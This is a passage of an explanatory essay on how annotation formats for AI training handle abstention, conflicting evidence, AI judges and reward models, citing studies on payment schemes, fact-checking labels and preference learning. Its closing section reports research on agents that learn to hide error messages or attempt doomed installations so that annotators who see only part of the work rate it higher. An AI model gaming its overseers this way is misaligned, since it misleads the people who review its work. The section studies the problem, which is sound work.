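The last row shows the obvious drawback of multiplying, which is that a careful annotator loses the whole bonus over one mistake. But Shah and Zhou prove that no more lenient scheme works if the developer wants honest abstentions and refuses to pay a bonus to someone whose every attempted answer is wrong. They also show why an annotator who always abstains has to receive something. If always abstaining earned nothing, a person who was unsure about everything would do better to guess on the question they felt surest about.

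They tried the scheme in nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Workers under the new scheme made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers who had no "not sure" option and earned a fixed amount per correct answer. The majority vote of 3 to 11 workers was also usually more accurate, often with half the errors or fewer, for similar or lower total pay. The scheme added the "not sure" option and changed the payment at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

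The scheme needs questions with known answers, so it can't score a choice between two birthday poems. For the drug question, a developer could include unmarked test comparisons in which one response contains a documented error.

Training a language model to abstain involves a similar trade-off. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewarded a small model for declining questions that have no answer. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model got 46.1% of those right and declined 82.4% of the unanswerable ones. The full penalty reduced lazy abstention and raised accuracy on answerable questions to 57.2%, but the model then declined only 68.1% of the unanswerable ones.

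### Rules that vote or abstain

Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, built a system that labels data with short hand-written rules instead of annotators. Like Belnap's informants, a rule can vote "true", vote "false" or abstain. One task was to find sentences in which a chemical causes a disease. A typical rule looks for the word "causes" between the two names. It votes "true" if the chemical comes first, "false" if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word is missing.

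Unlike Belnap's computer, Snorkel estimates how accurate each rule is, without seeing any correct answers. For each item, it adds up three kinds of terms:

score = Σ uⱼ × [rule j votes] + Σ wⱼ × [rule j votes correctly] + Σ cⱼₖ × [rules j and k give the same output]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement holds and 0 otherwise. The probability of a set of votes and true labels is proportional to e raised to the total score. Because the true labels are unknown, Snorkel sums this probability over every possible labelling and fits the weights that make the observed votes most probable.

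A small case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose that three rules make independent errors. When both rules in a pair vote, rules 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, rules 1 and 3 agree 66%, and rules 2 and 3 agree 62%. Two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their accuracies a₁ and a₂ satisfy

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The three pairs give three equations. If the rules do better than chance, the solution is accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Each rule's vote then has weight ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is the rule's accuracy, so the weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85.

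| Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Abstains | False | 0.79 |
| True | False | False | 0.49 |
| Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | 0.50 |

The last two rows have almost the same label, although the rules conflict in one and supply no evidence in the other. The table of votes shows this difference, but a model trained only on the probabilities can't learn it.

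Across five applications, weighting the rules by estimated accuracy made the labels 0.1 to 7.0 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote did. The average item had only 1.2 to 2.3 votes, and weights make no difference when only one rule votes on an item.

The estimates can be badly wrong if rules duplicate one another. Ratner and colleagues describe an example with ten rules. Five are identical and no better than a coin toss, and the other five are independent and 99% accurate. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the identical rules are 100% accurate and the good ones 50%. The third kind of term in the score is meant to account for this duplication. Annotators who all consult the same chatbot could cause the same error.

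Snorkel also assumes that an abstention is not evidence about the true label, since its term for whether a rule votes doesn't involve that label. If the absence of the word "causes" makes the relation less likely, Snorkel doesn't use that information. The atelectasis labels suggest that ignoring such information can lead to worse results.

A model trained on the rules' labels can sometimes correctly label an item on which every rule abstained. All 33 rules abstained on a sentence about myasthenia gravis "presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", but a neural network trained on Snorkel's labels correctly identified magnesium as the cause. This single example doesn't show how often the network is right in such cases.

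### Listing the cases that no rule covers

A developer can sometimes find out in advance where a labeller will abstain. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had a language model fill in a form for each prompt and response. The form has ten possible topics and nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the prompt asks for a specific method and whether the response is a refusal. Eight rules turn the completed form into one of five ranked verdicts. For example, refusing to explain a method on a sensitive topic is a "justified refusal". The labeller prefers the response with the higher verdict and abstains if no rule fits.

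There are only 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 ways to fill in the form, so the researchers could check them all. No rule covers 476 of them. In 384 of these, the topic, such as gambling, is outside the categories the rules deal with. The other 92 are plain questions on a sensitive topic, such as "How common is shoplifting?", that don't ask for a method or mention study, history or fiction. The rules don't settle whether a chatbot should answer them. The developer can now write a ninth rule, which would have been harder if the labeller had always guessed.

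The 476 forms are 9% of the total, but plain questions are probably common among real prompts. Of the researchers' 481 pairs of responses, 11 ended in a tie and 5 contained a response that no rule covered. The records list the two reasons separately, although neither kind of pair is used in training. The 5 is probably too low, because the researchers had selected pairs that an earlier version of the labeller could decide. When two other language models answered the prompt questions for the remaining 465 pairs, 10 pairs lost their label with one model and 29 with the other because no rule applied.

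The labeller can abstain when no rule fits, but the language model has to answer yes or no to every question on the form, so it still has to guess when it can't tell. The model agreed with a panel of six people 76% of the time on whether a prompt asks for actionable steps, and all 43 of its errors were wrong "yes" answers.

The language model also failed to complete the form for 8 of 200 test prompts, replying instead with a refusal or a message of support. All 8 were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. Deleting them would remove 4% of all the data but 36% of that group. Lyu and Rahmani kept them in their records as failures and did not fill in default answers.

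### A task that the camera does not show

In 2017, contractors could press "can't tell" when a simulated pendulum had swung off the screen, but the AI systems that now judge real robots don't have that option. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 systems that estimate a robot's progress from video. In 22 of its 1,117 videos, the camera view contains no evidence about the task.

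Seven general-purpose models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, received these videos in two formats. In the first, the model received two frames one second apart and had to answer +1 for progress or −1 for a setback. Six of the seven models reported progress on 55–99% of these steps. In the second, the model received the whole sequence and scored each frame from 0 to 100. The scores stayed nearly constant and rose on at most 7.2% of steps. The forced choice therefore caused much of the falsely reported progress. But three specialised reward models, which did not use that format, also reported progress on 60–66% of the steps.

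"Progress" is a sensible guess, since the robot was advancing in 182 of the 194 steps that counted. But once stored, the guess looks just like an answer based on something the model saw.

A constant score isn't an abstention either, because it could also mean that the robot stood still. The benchmark counted constant scores as errors. In another video, a robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which did not show the opener going in. A robot trained on the second score would learn that it had failed. Liang and colleagues conclude that systems need a separate output for outcomes they can't see, which none of the 27 systems had.

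Five systems with separate inputs for several cameras did better with a poor main view plus two other camera views than with one good view alone. If a system could report missing evidence, the developer would know when the other cameras were worth checking.

### Who pays for the second look

For text, reviewing a comparison that the first judge couldn't decide usually means paying another person. If an ordinary judgement costs $1 and an expert's costs $15, the first pass over 1,000 comparisons costs $1,000. If 400 of those end in abstentions, expert review costs another $6,000. A search tool that settled 250 of the 400 would reduce the expert's bill to $2,250.

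Shah and Zhou suggest using the pattern of abstentions to estimate how hard each question is, then sending the hardest to an expert or to more ordinary workers. The cheaper option depends on what share of ordinary workers can judge the question. If one in five can, finding one takes five people on average and costs $5. If only one in twenty can, finding one costs $20, and the expert is cheaper. Using ordinary workers works only if those who can't judge the question honestly abstain, because otherwise the developer can't tell whose answer to trust.

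Deleting these items saves this money, but it leaves users worse off, because the chatbot gets no feedback on the questions that ordinary people find hardest to check. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that writes poems, but it is much harder to defend for one that gives advice about drugs.

Reviewing an item again doesn't help if nobody could judge it. For example, no expert can establish how good a polite reply to "Hello" is. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding ratings that don't reflect a preference, or giving them less weight, so developers can safely leave "can't tell" labels for such items out of training.

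## Verdicts on factual claims and by AI judges

Fact-checkers regularly find no evidence about a claim, or evidence on both sides, and some fact-checking datasets have labels for these outcomes. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) describes one such dataset, AVeriTeC, which contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Earlier datasets typically sorted claims into "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", and AVeriTeC adds "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The four labels resemble the four values of Belnap–Dunn logic.

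| Label | Share of claims | Nearest logical value |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 26.8% | True only |
| Refuted | 58.4% | False only |
| Not enough evidence | 8.3% | Neither |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 6.5% | Both |

Refuted claims dominate because journalists mostly check claims that they suspect are false or misleading.

One annotator searched the web, recorded the evidence as questions and answers, and gave a verdict. Another saw only those questions and answers and gave a second verdict. The two verdicts differed for about a quarter of the claims, and new annotators then repeated both steps. If the verdicts still differed, the team dropped the claim, so AVeriTeC records conflict between sources but not lasting disagreement between annotators.

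A second group of annotators repeated the work for 100 claims. Their agreement with the first group was 0.619, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chance here means agreeing a quarter of the time, so the groups gave the same verdict on about 71 claims. A second score, which accounts for the large share of refuted claims, was 0.503. Neither score shows how well people agree on the conflict label, because only six or seven of 100 typical claims have it.

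### When missing evidence counts against a claim

Fact-checkers often call a claim false because nobody has produced evidence for it. AVeriTeC's instructions tell annotators to choose "not enough evidence" in such cases, unless evidence would be expected if the claim were true. For example, annotators may choose "refuted" for "Shakira is Canadian". No source denies it outright, but so much is known about the singer that a Canadian connection would have turned up.

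Another claim was that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. The annotator found no earlier one, but records of one might never have been put online, so the right label is "not enough evidence". Belnap's computer would treat both cases of missing evidence alike because it considers only what informants have told it, while a fact-checker must also judge whether someone would have reported the event if it had happened.

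For claims with two parts, the instructions match the logic's table for "and". If one part is refuted, the whole claim is refuted, even if there is too little evidence about the other part. If one part is supported and the other lacks evidence, the whole claim lacks evidence.

### Can a system learn the conflict label?

Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a fact-checking system that combines evidence the way Belnap's computer does. A small language model labels each question and answer as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant. The system reports a conflict if there is evidence on both sides, and "not enough evidence" if there is none.

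The team ran this system on the annotators' evidence and on evidence from its own web search. They also asked GPT-3.5 for verdicts without a search tool. These are the F1 scores for each label:

| System | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' evidence | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Evidence from its own search | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5, no search | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

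All three did worst on conflicting evidence. Even with the annotators' evidence, only a tenth of the claims that the system labeled as conflicting had that label from the annotators. The errors usually occurred when a question only added context to a supported claim and the model mistook it for a refutation.

These systems date from 2023, and a current model would surely make fewer such mistakes, but under this rule a single mistake can still produce a false conflict. The test set has 875 supported or refuted claims and 63 conflicts. Suppose each of the 875 has three pieces of evidence that all point the same way, and the model reverses one piece in ten. It would then report about 236 false conflicts, so even if it found all 63 real ones, only 21% of its conflict labels would be correct. If it reversed one piece in a hundred, it would report about 26 false conflicts, and 71% of the labels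 would be correct. Because conflicts are rare and a single error can trigger the label, reliable conflict labels depend on either a very accurate model or a rule that requires more than one piece of evidence on each side.

The label also covers two different situations, a problem that better reading of the evidence would not solve. Sources may contradict each other, as when two witnesses give incompatible accounts, or the claim may be true but misleading. The instructions give the example "Alice has never lost an election", where Alice has only ever run unopposed. No source contradicts this claim, so a perfect model would find only support for it and the rule would return "supported", which is wrong according to the dataset.

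A better record would separate what a claim states from what it suggests. The claim "Alice has never lost an election" is true only, and its suggestion that she has beaten rivals in elections is false only, so neither involves conflicting evidence. The label also covers claims that a recent change has made misleading, such as "Alice is a strong supporter of industrial subsidies" when she used to oppose them. Adding dates to that claim would remove the apparent conflict. A model trained on the merged label has to learn several different problems as one category from about 200 examples.

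### Neutral steps in mathematical solutions

A middle label can also postpone a decision. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) describes PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels for individual steps in a language model's solutions to mathematics problems. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They used "neutral" for ambiguous steps, such as those that were subtly misleading or technically valid but a poor idea.

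The researchers trained a reward model to predict the label after each step, so "neutral" remained a separate output during training. They decided how to count it only afterwards. A solution's score is the probability that every step is correct, which they calculated by multiplying the step probabilities.

For example, suppose the reward model predicts these labels for a solution with three steps:

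| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The score is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.81 if neutral counts as correct, and 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.41 if it counts as incorrect. A tutor for beginners might use the stricter score, because a misleading step can confuse a student even if the answer is right.

The researchers counted neutral steps as correct in their main results. Counting them as incorrect instead changed accuracy by less than a percentage point when they used the reward model to choose among many solutions to each problem. The neutral label therefore did little for accuracy in this test, and its main benefit was to leave open how to count those steps. It shares a weakness with AVeriTeC's conflict label, since a valid step that leads nowhere and a step that misleads the reader get the same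 mark.

### Asking an AI judge two questions

Instead of adding a middle label, a developer can have an AI judge supply Belnap's two bits directly. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, call this bilateral evaluation. It works as follows:

1. The developer gives the judge a claim, such as a question together with a proposed answer.
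2. One prompt asks whether the judge can verify the claim. The reply must end with "verified" or "cannot verify".
3. A separate prompt asks whether the judge can refute the claim. The reply must end with "refuted" or "cannot refute".
4. The developer repeats each prompt several times and takes the most common answer.
5. The two answers together give one of four outcomes.

The researchers tested this on 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, which has short factual questions. Half of the answers were right. The judges were three large models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) and three smaller ones. The large models gave these outcomes:

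| Can verify | Can refute | Outcome | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True only | 21.1% | 22.8% |
| No | Yes | False only | 37.8% | 35.7% |
| Yes | Yes | Both | 30.1% | 31.0% |
| No | No | Neither | 11.0% | 10.6% |

Only the first two outcomes count as verdicts, so coverage (the share of items with a verdict) was a little under 60%. For comparison, the same models had to answer a single question about every claim, whether it was true or false. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims.

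| Benchmark | Models | Macro-F1, two questions | Coverage, two questions | Macro-F1, one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Large | 0.699 | 58.9% | 0.633 |
| GPQA | Small | 0.608 | 50.4% | 0.559 |
| SimpleQA | Large | 0.736 | 58.4% | 0.657 |
| SimpleQA | Small | 0.624 | 49.9% | 0.570 |

On average, the second question raised macro-F1 by about 6 points and lowered coverage by 46.

The two-question score leaves out every item on which the judge abstained, so this comparison is not a fair test of whether two questions make a better judge. The large models gave verdicts on about 234 of the 400 SimpleQA items. If macro-F1 is roughly equal to accuracy here, they got 172 right. Settling the other 166 by coin toss would have brought the total to about 255, compared with 263 for the one-question judge, which answered everything. The result is the same in the other three rows, where the one-question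 judge is ahead by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. The two-question judge's whole gain could therefore come from skipping hard items.

A fairer test would score the one-question judge on the same 234 items, or let it skip the 166 items on which its repeated answers varied most. Allen and colleagues argue against using a model's confidence to decide when it should abstain, because language models estimate their own confidence badly. But measuring how much repeated answers vary doesn't require the model to estimate its confidence. Asking two questions also takes about twice as many tokens as asking one, and a developer could use the extra tokens to repeat the single question.

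The abstentions may still be useful. If the one-question judge also got 172 of the 234 items right, it was right on only 91 of the other 166, or 55%. The second question would then identify claims on which the judge does little better than chance, which a developer would want a person to check.

### What "both" and "neither" mean for a judge

The two kinds of abstention, conflicting evidence and no evidence, may not mean what their names suggest. With one style of prompt on SimpleQA, the GPT models rated 59.0% of the claims as both verifiable and refutable, and 0.1% as neither. The Claude models rated 19.6% as both and 30.4% as neither. The claims were the same, so the difference comes from the judges. A judge that tends to answer yes to any question will report conflicting evidence for many claims, and one with a high standard of proof will often report no evidence.

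The questions also have short, settled answers. If a judge marks the same answer as both verified and refuted, this suggests that the judge is inconsistent, and is little evidence of whether reliable sources disagree.

A judge can label a claim "neither" even when there is real disagreement about it. In an example from Allen and colleagues, the judge can neither verify nor refute the claim that the discovery of America took place in 1492, because there are different views about who discovered America. In another example, GPT-4o can neither verify nor refute that aspirin is safe for the heart, since low doses protect some people but can cause bleeding in others. There is plenty of evidence on both sides in each case, but the judge treats neither side as conclusive.

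This happens because questions such as "Can you verify this?" ask for proof, whereas Belnap's bits record whether anyone has reported any evidence. A developer who wants to find disputed claims should ask what evidence there is for and against each claim, and set a standard of proof afterwards.

Conflict is easier to interpret when it arises between two sources. The researchers built a small database about medicines with 28 general rules, some deliberately false, such as a rule that benzodiazepines are not addictive. A program derived 712 further statements from the rules and 200 facts about particular drugs, and an AI judge checked each one. The program found 92 conflicts, including one for each of the 25 opioids that the rules implied were not addictive.

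The program could still use its other conclusions because, as in Belnap–Dunn logic, these conflicts did not spread to them. The researchers had planted the errors, so the experiment doesn't show how many mistakes the method would find in a real medical database.

### Verdicts that change with the order

An AI judge that compares two responses can contradict itself by preferring A when A comes first and B when B comes first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) suggested asking in both orders, declaring a winner only if the same response wins both times, and otherwise recording a tie. This has become common practice.

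A judge that adds a bonus b to whichever response comes first will pick A in both orders only if A's true lead is greater than b, and B only if B's lead is greater than b. For any smaller lead, the verdict changes with the order and the developer records a tie. This is Rao and Kupper's threshold rule without the random error, with the size of the judge's bias as the threshold. If b is 2, a pair in which A leads by 1.5 becomes a tie, although a judge with a bias of 1 would have picked A. If the developer switches to a judge with a smaller bias, the number of ties falls even though the responses haven't changed.

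The tie is a cautious label because it prevents the order of the responses from deciding the winner. But it hides the difference between a judge that rated the responses equal twice and one that picked a different winner each time. The four-valued preference relations place these cases in different cells, like the *equal* and *split* versions of the knee comparison. Storing both verdicts requires no extra calls, since the developer has already run the judge twice. The developer can then send the order-dependent pairs to another judge and keep the real ties as they are.

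AI judges can also give the same output different scores in different runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier) found that the scores were sometimes so inconsistent that they were almost arbitrary. One remedy is to use the probabilities that a judge assigns to all its possible verdicts. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that taking the mean of this distribution consistently worked better than taking the most likely verdict.

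A mean, like a share of votes, can hide a split, so storing the full set of probabilities is safer. However, these probabilities describe one judge's uncertainty and may be only weakly related to how much people would disagree.

### Cycles among three or more responses

Even a judge whose verdicts never depend on the order in which responses are shown may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. In *Taming the Judge*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on *RewardBench 2*, where each prompt outside the Ties section has four responses and therefore six possible comparisons. On average, AI judges produced at least one cycle for 4.9% of prompts, and the worst judge did so for 6.7%. Tossing a coin for every comparison would produce a cycle for 62.5% of prompts, so the judges were mostly consistent.

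The researchers remove cycles during reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model being trained writes several responses, and an AI judge compares every pair. A program then deletes the fewest judgements needed to remove every cycle. Each response's reward is the number of remaining comparisons it won minus the number it lost, rescaled within the group. A tie adds nothing to either count.

This works well when one judgement contradicts several others. Suppose the judge prefers A to B and C, B to C and D, and C to D, but also prefers D to A. Deleting the last judgement breaks every cycle and leaves the order A, B, C, D.

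With a single cycle of three, the result is arbitrary. Each response has one win and one loss, so simple counting gives all three a reward of 0. To break the cycle, the program can delete any one of the three judgements:

| Deleted judgement | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A over B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B over C | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| C over A | 1 | 0 | −1 |

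Each deletion puts a different response first. The model then trains on a definite ranking, even though the contradiction gave no reason to favour any response.

In the main experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 52.7 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, up from 49.0 before training. It scored 51.4 when its reward was each response's share of wins, with no cycles removed. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with a different algorithm scored 52.3 with cycles removed and 51.8 with shares of wins, but the model trained on shares of wins did slightly better on a writing benchmark.

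The researchers also compared ways of breaking cycles:

| Treatment of cycles | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Leave them in | 51.2 |
| Delete random judgements from each cycle | 51.6 |
| Reverse random judgements in each cycle | 51.0 |
| Delete as few judgements as possible | 52.7 |

These figures favour the minimal deletions, but each is a model's best score at any point in two training runs, so differences of about a point could be partly luck.

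A judge that applies several criteria consistently can also produce a cycle, so deletion may remove judgements that are not mistakes. Suppose three responses rank A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity and C, A, B for brevity, and the judge compares them in pairs, choosing the one that ranks higher on two of the three criteria. It prefers A to B for accuracy and brevity, B to C for accuracy and clarity, and C to A for clarity and brevity. Deleting one of these judgements hides a trade-off that the developer may want to know about, since some users, for example, care most about brevity. The developer could leave cycles out of the reward but keep the original judgements in a log.

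### When a prompt turns doubt into a tie

How often a judge produces cycles also depends on whether the prompt encourages ties. One prompt that Liu and colleagues tested tells the judge to answer "tie" if the difference in quality is small, if both responses are reasonable but focus on different aspects, or if the judge cannot determine which is better. The first case is close to a real tie, the second may be a conflict, and the third may be a lack of evidence.

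With this prompt, the judge produced cycles for only 2.3% of test prompts, compared with 5.7–6.7% for three prompts that asked for a clear winner where possible. Its accuracy was also the lowest, at 76.8% compared with 82.0–85.7%. The researchers conclude that more accurate prompts tend to be less consistent. But part of this pattern comes from how they measure consistency and accuracy. A tie can't be part of a cycle, but it counts as an error when one response is known to be better, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have no cycles and an accuracy of zero.

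The cautious prompt did not produce worse chatbots, despite its lower accuracy. When the reward was each response's share of wins, it gave the best Arena-Hard score of the four prompts, 51.4 compared with 50.0–51.2. With cycles removed, it came second. The differences are small, but they suggest that making the judge pick a winner for every pair can add as much noise as information. The experiment can't show which of the three reasons for a tie mattered, because the judge gave all three the same label.

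### Sets of reasonable answers

Before relying on an AI judge, a developer usually checks how often its verdicts match those of annotators. This check can mislead if the annotators had to pick one answer when they found several reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice with response sets, in which annotators select every answer they find reasonable. An annotator asked whether a comment is toxic might select both "yes" and "no", perhaps because the comment would be an insult among strangers but a joke among friends.

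The study's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), explains mathematically what a forced choice loses. Let y be the share of annotators who find only "yes" reasonable, n the share who find only "no" reasonable, and b the share who find both reasonable. If a fraction f of the last group picks "yes" when forced, then

share of forced "yes" answers = y + f × b

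Suppose 60% of annotators answer "yes". Very different groups could have produced this result:

| Only "yes" (y) | Only "no" (n) | Both (b) | Fraction of "both" who pick "yes" (f) | Forced "yes" | Find "yes" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | – | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 60% | 70% |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.5 | 60% | 100% |

Annotators disagree outright in the first row, while in the last they all find "yes" reasonable. Collecting more forced choices would make the 60% estimate more precise but could not show which row is right.

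A developer can recover the sets by asking some of the annotators both questions. If half of those who picked "yes" also find "no" reasonable, that is 30% of everyone. If a quarter of those who picked "no" also find "yes" reasonable, that adds 10%, which gives the 40% in the middle row. To apply these rates to other comments, the developer has to assume that people resolve their doubts about those comments in the same way.

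The lost information can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Suppose annotators review 100 comments and consider only "toxic" a reasonable label for 40, only "not toxic" for 30, and both labels reasonable for the other 30. When forced to choose one label, they answer "not toxic" for those last 30.

Judge X marks exactly the same answers as reasonable that the annotators do, but labels the disputed comments "toxic" when forced to choose. Judge Y rates all the disputed comments as harmless and misses 10 of the clearly toxic ones.

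| Measure | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with forced choices | 70% | 90% |
| Agreement with response sets | 100% | 60% |
| Comments found that could reasonably count as toxic, out of 70 | 70 | 30 |

Judge Y scores 20 points higher on the standard check. If the developer uses judge Y to hide every comment that could reasonably count as toxic, it will miss 40 of the 70.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Judges selected using checks based on forced choices performed as much as 31% worse than those selected using response sets. As in the example, the cause is that people and language models resolve their doubts differently when they have to pick one answer.

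When every item has one reasonable answer, the two formats give the same information and forced choice is simpler. Response sets also let annotators who want to finish quickly select everything. The developer could catch this by hiding a few clear-cut items among the others, just as Shah and Zhou's payment scheme relies on questions with known answers.

A yes-or-no task can also record the sets with one extra button. The first version of the study suggests adding "maybe" and telling annotators to press it whenever both answers are reasonable. Without that instruction, some people would press "maybe" when they don't understand the comment. The yes-or-no format allows the sets "yes", "no" and both, but no empty set. An annotator who can't read the language of a comment has no basis for selecting or ruling out either answer. If that person selects both, the data will wrongly show that they found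 both answers reasonable, so a task with such comments also needs a "can't tell" button.

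## What the trained model does

An annotation format that does not record conflicting or missing evidence matters to users only if this changes how the trained model behaves. For conflict, the most general result comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which studies "hidden context": anything that affected a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed.

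In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on college admissions, and asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users who have low incomes, and −1 to everyone else, who find it a slight nuisance. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so showing it does good overall. But users vote 80–20 against it, and a Bradley–Terry model scores a response that includes it 1.39 below one that leaves it out.

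### A winner that most annotators voted against

With three or more responses, the trained model may not rank the majority's favourite first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against the others. This happens because, at the best fit, each response's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, so a response with more wins gets a higher score no matter which responses it beat. The proof assumes unlimited data and the same number of comparisons for every pair.

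An example from the proof works with ten annotators and three responses. The table gives the value of each response to each group:

| Annotators | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

A beats both B and C by six votes to four, and B beats C by nine to one. A has the highest average value, but B gets the highest score because it receives 13 votes in total, compared with 12 for A and 5 for C. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.15 above A, so the reward model predicts that 54% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

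Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the six who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, A would win with 12 points, against 11 for C and 7 for B.

None of this matters when disagreement is only noise. If hidden context shifts the value of every response by random amounts from the same distribution, the ranking normally matches the average values. Average value is also not always the better guide, because it gives a lot of influence to a few people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

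A conflict label would not show how much each response is worth on average. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. If B is instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the rest, its average is −1, but the annotators still split evenly. No method that uses only their choices can distinguish the two cases. A developer who records the conflict knows not to trust a winner, but to find out which response does more good, they have to ask how much the choice matters to each side.

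### Two sets of instructions in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The reward model could at first predict from the prompt which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the other criterion. They then trained ordinary and distributional reward models on plain A-or-B labels. The distributional models included one that predicts a mean and variance and one that predicts probabilities for ten possible scores.

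The test used 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of pairs. The ten-score model did so in 32% when the researchers used its average score, but in 13% when they used a pessimistic score, the bottom 1% of the predicted distribution. With either score, its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

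The pessimistic score works because harmful but helpful replies score differently on the two criteria, which gives them a larger standard deviation. In a normal distribution, the cutoff for the bottom 1% is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. A harmful reply with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 therefore gets −3.7, while a safe reply with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gets −2.3.

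This evidence comes from reward models, not from a chatbot trained with them, so it shows only which replies further training would have rewarded. If the developer knows which instructions each annotator followed, a simpler remedy is to train a separate reward model for each criterion and decide openly how to combine them. The distributional model is more useful when nobody kept that record, or when annotators interpreted the same instructions differently.

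### Rewarding what annotators cannot see

When annotators lack evidence, training can reward a model for changing what they see instead of doing better work. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model annotators who see only part of what an AI agent did. The annotators guess the rest and tend to prefer the run with the higher expected value under those guesses. The reward model is trained as if these judgements were accurate, so it learns how good a run looks rather than how good it is.

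In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The annotator sees only a log. In one version, the agent receives a reward of 1 for the drivers and another 10 for a working CUDA installation, and loses 5 for a failed attempt. The agent can also suppress error messages, but it loses 1 more for a hidden failure than for a visible one.

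Suppose the log reports that the drivers work and doesn't mention CUDA. Either the agent stopped there, for a total value of 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a total of −5. If the annotator thinks a hidden failure has probability h, then

apparent value of the silent log = (1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5) = 1 − 6h

The table shows that the installation succeeds, on average, half the time with a trusting annotator and a tenth of the time with a suspicious one.

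| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value, 50% success | Apparent value, h = 0.5 | True value, 10% success | Apparent value, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should log its errors but learns to hide them. The annotator would prefer logging only if it were more than 83% sure of a hidden failure. In the second case, the agent should stop, but stopping looks to the annotator like a hidden failure. The agent instead learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure proves that it has hidden nothing. In another example, the agent learns to produce long logs that the annotator doesn't want, because a success without logs could look like a skipped job.

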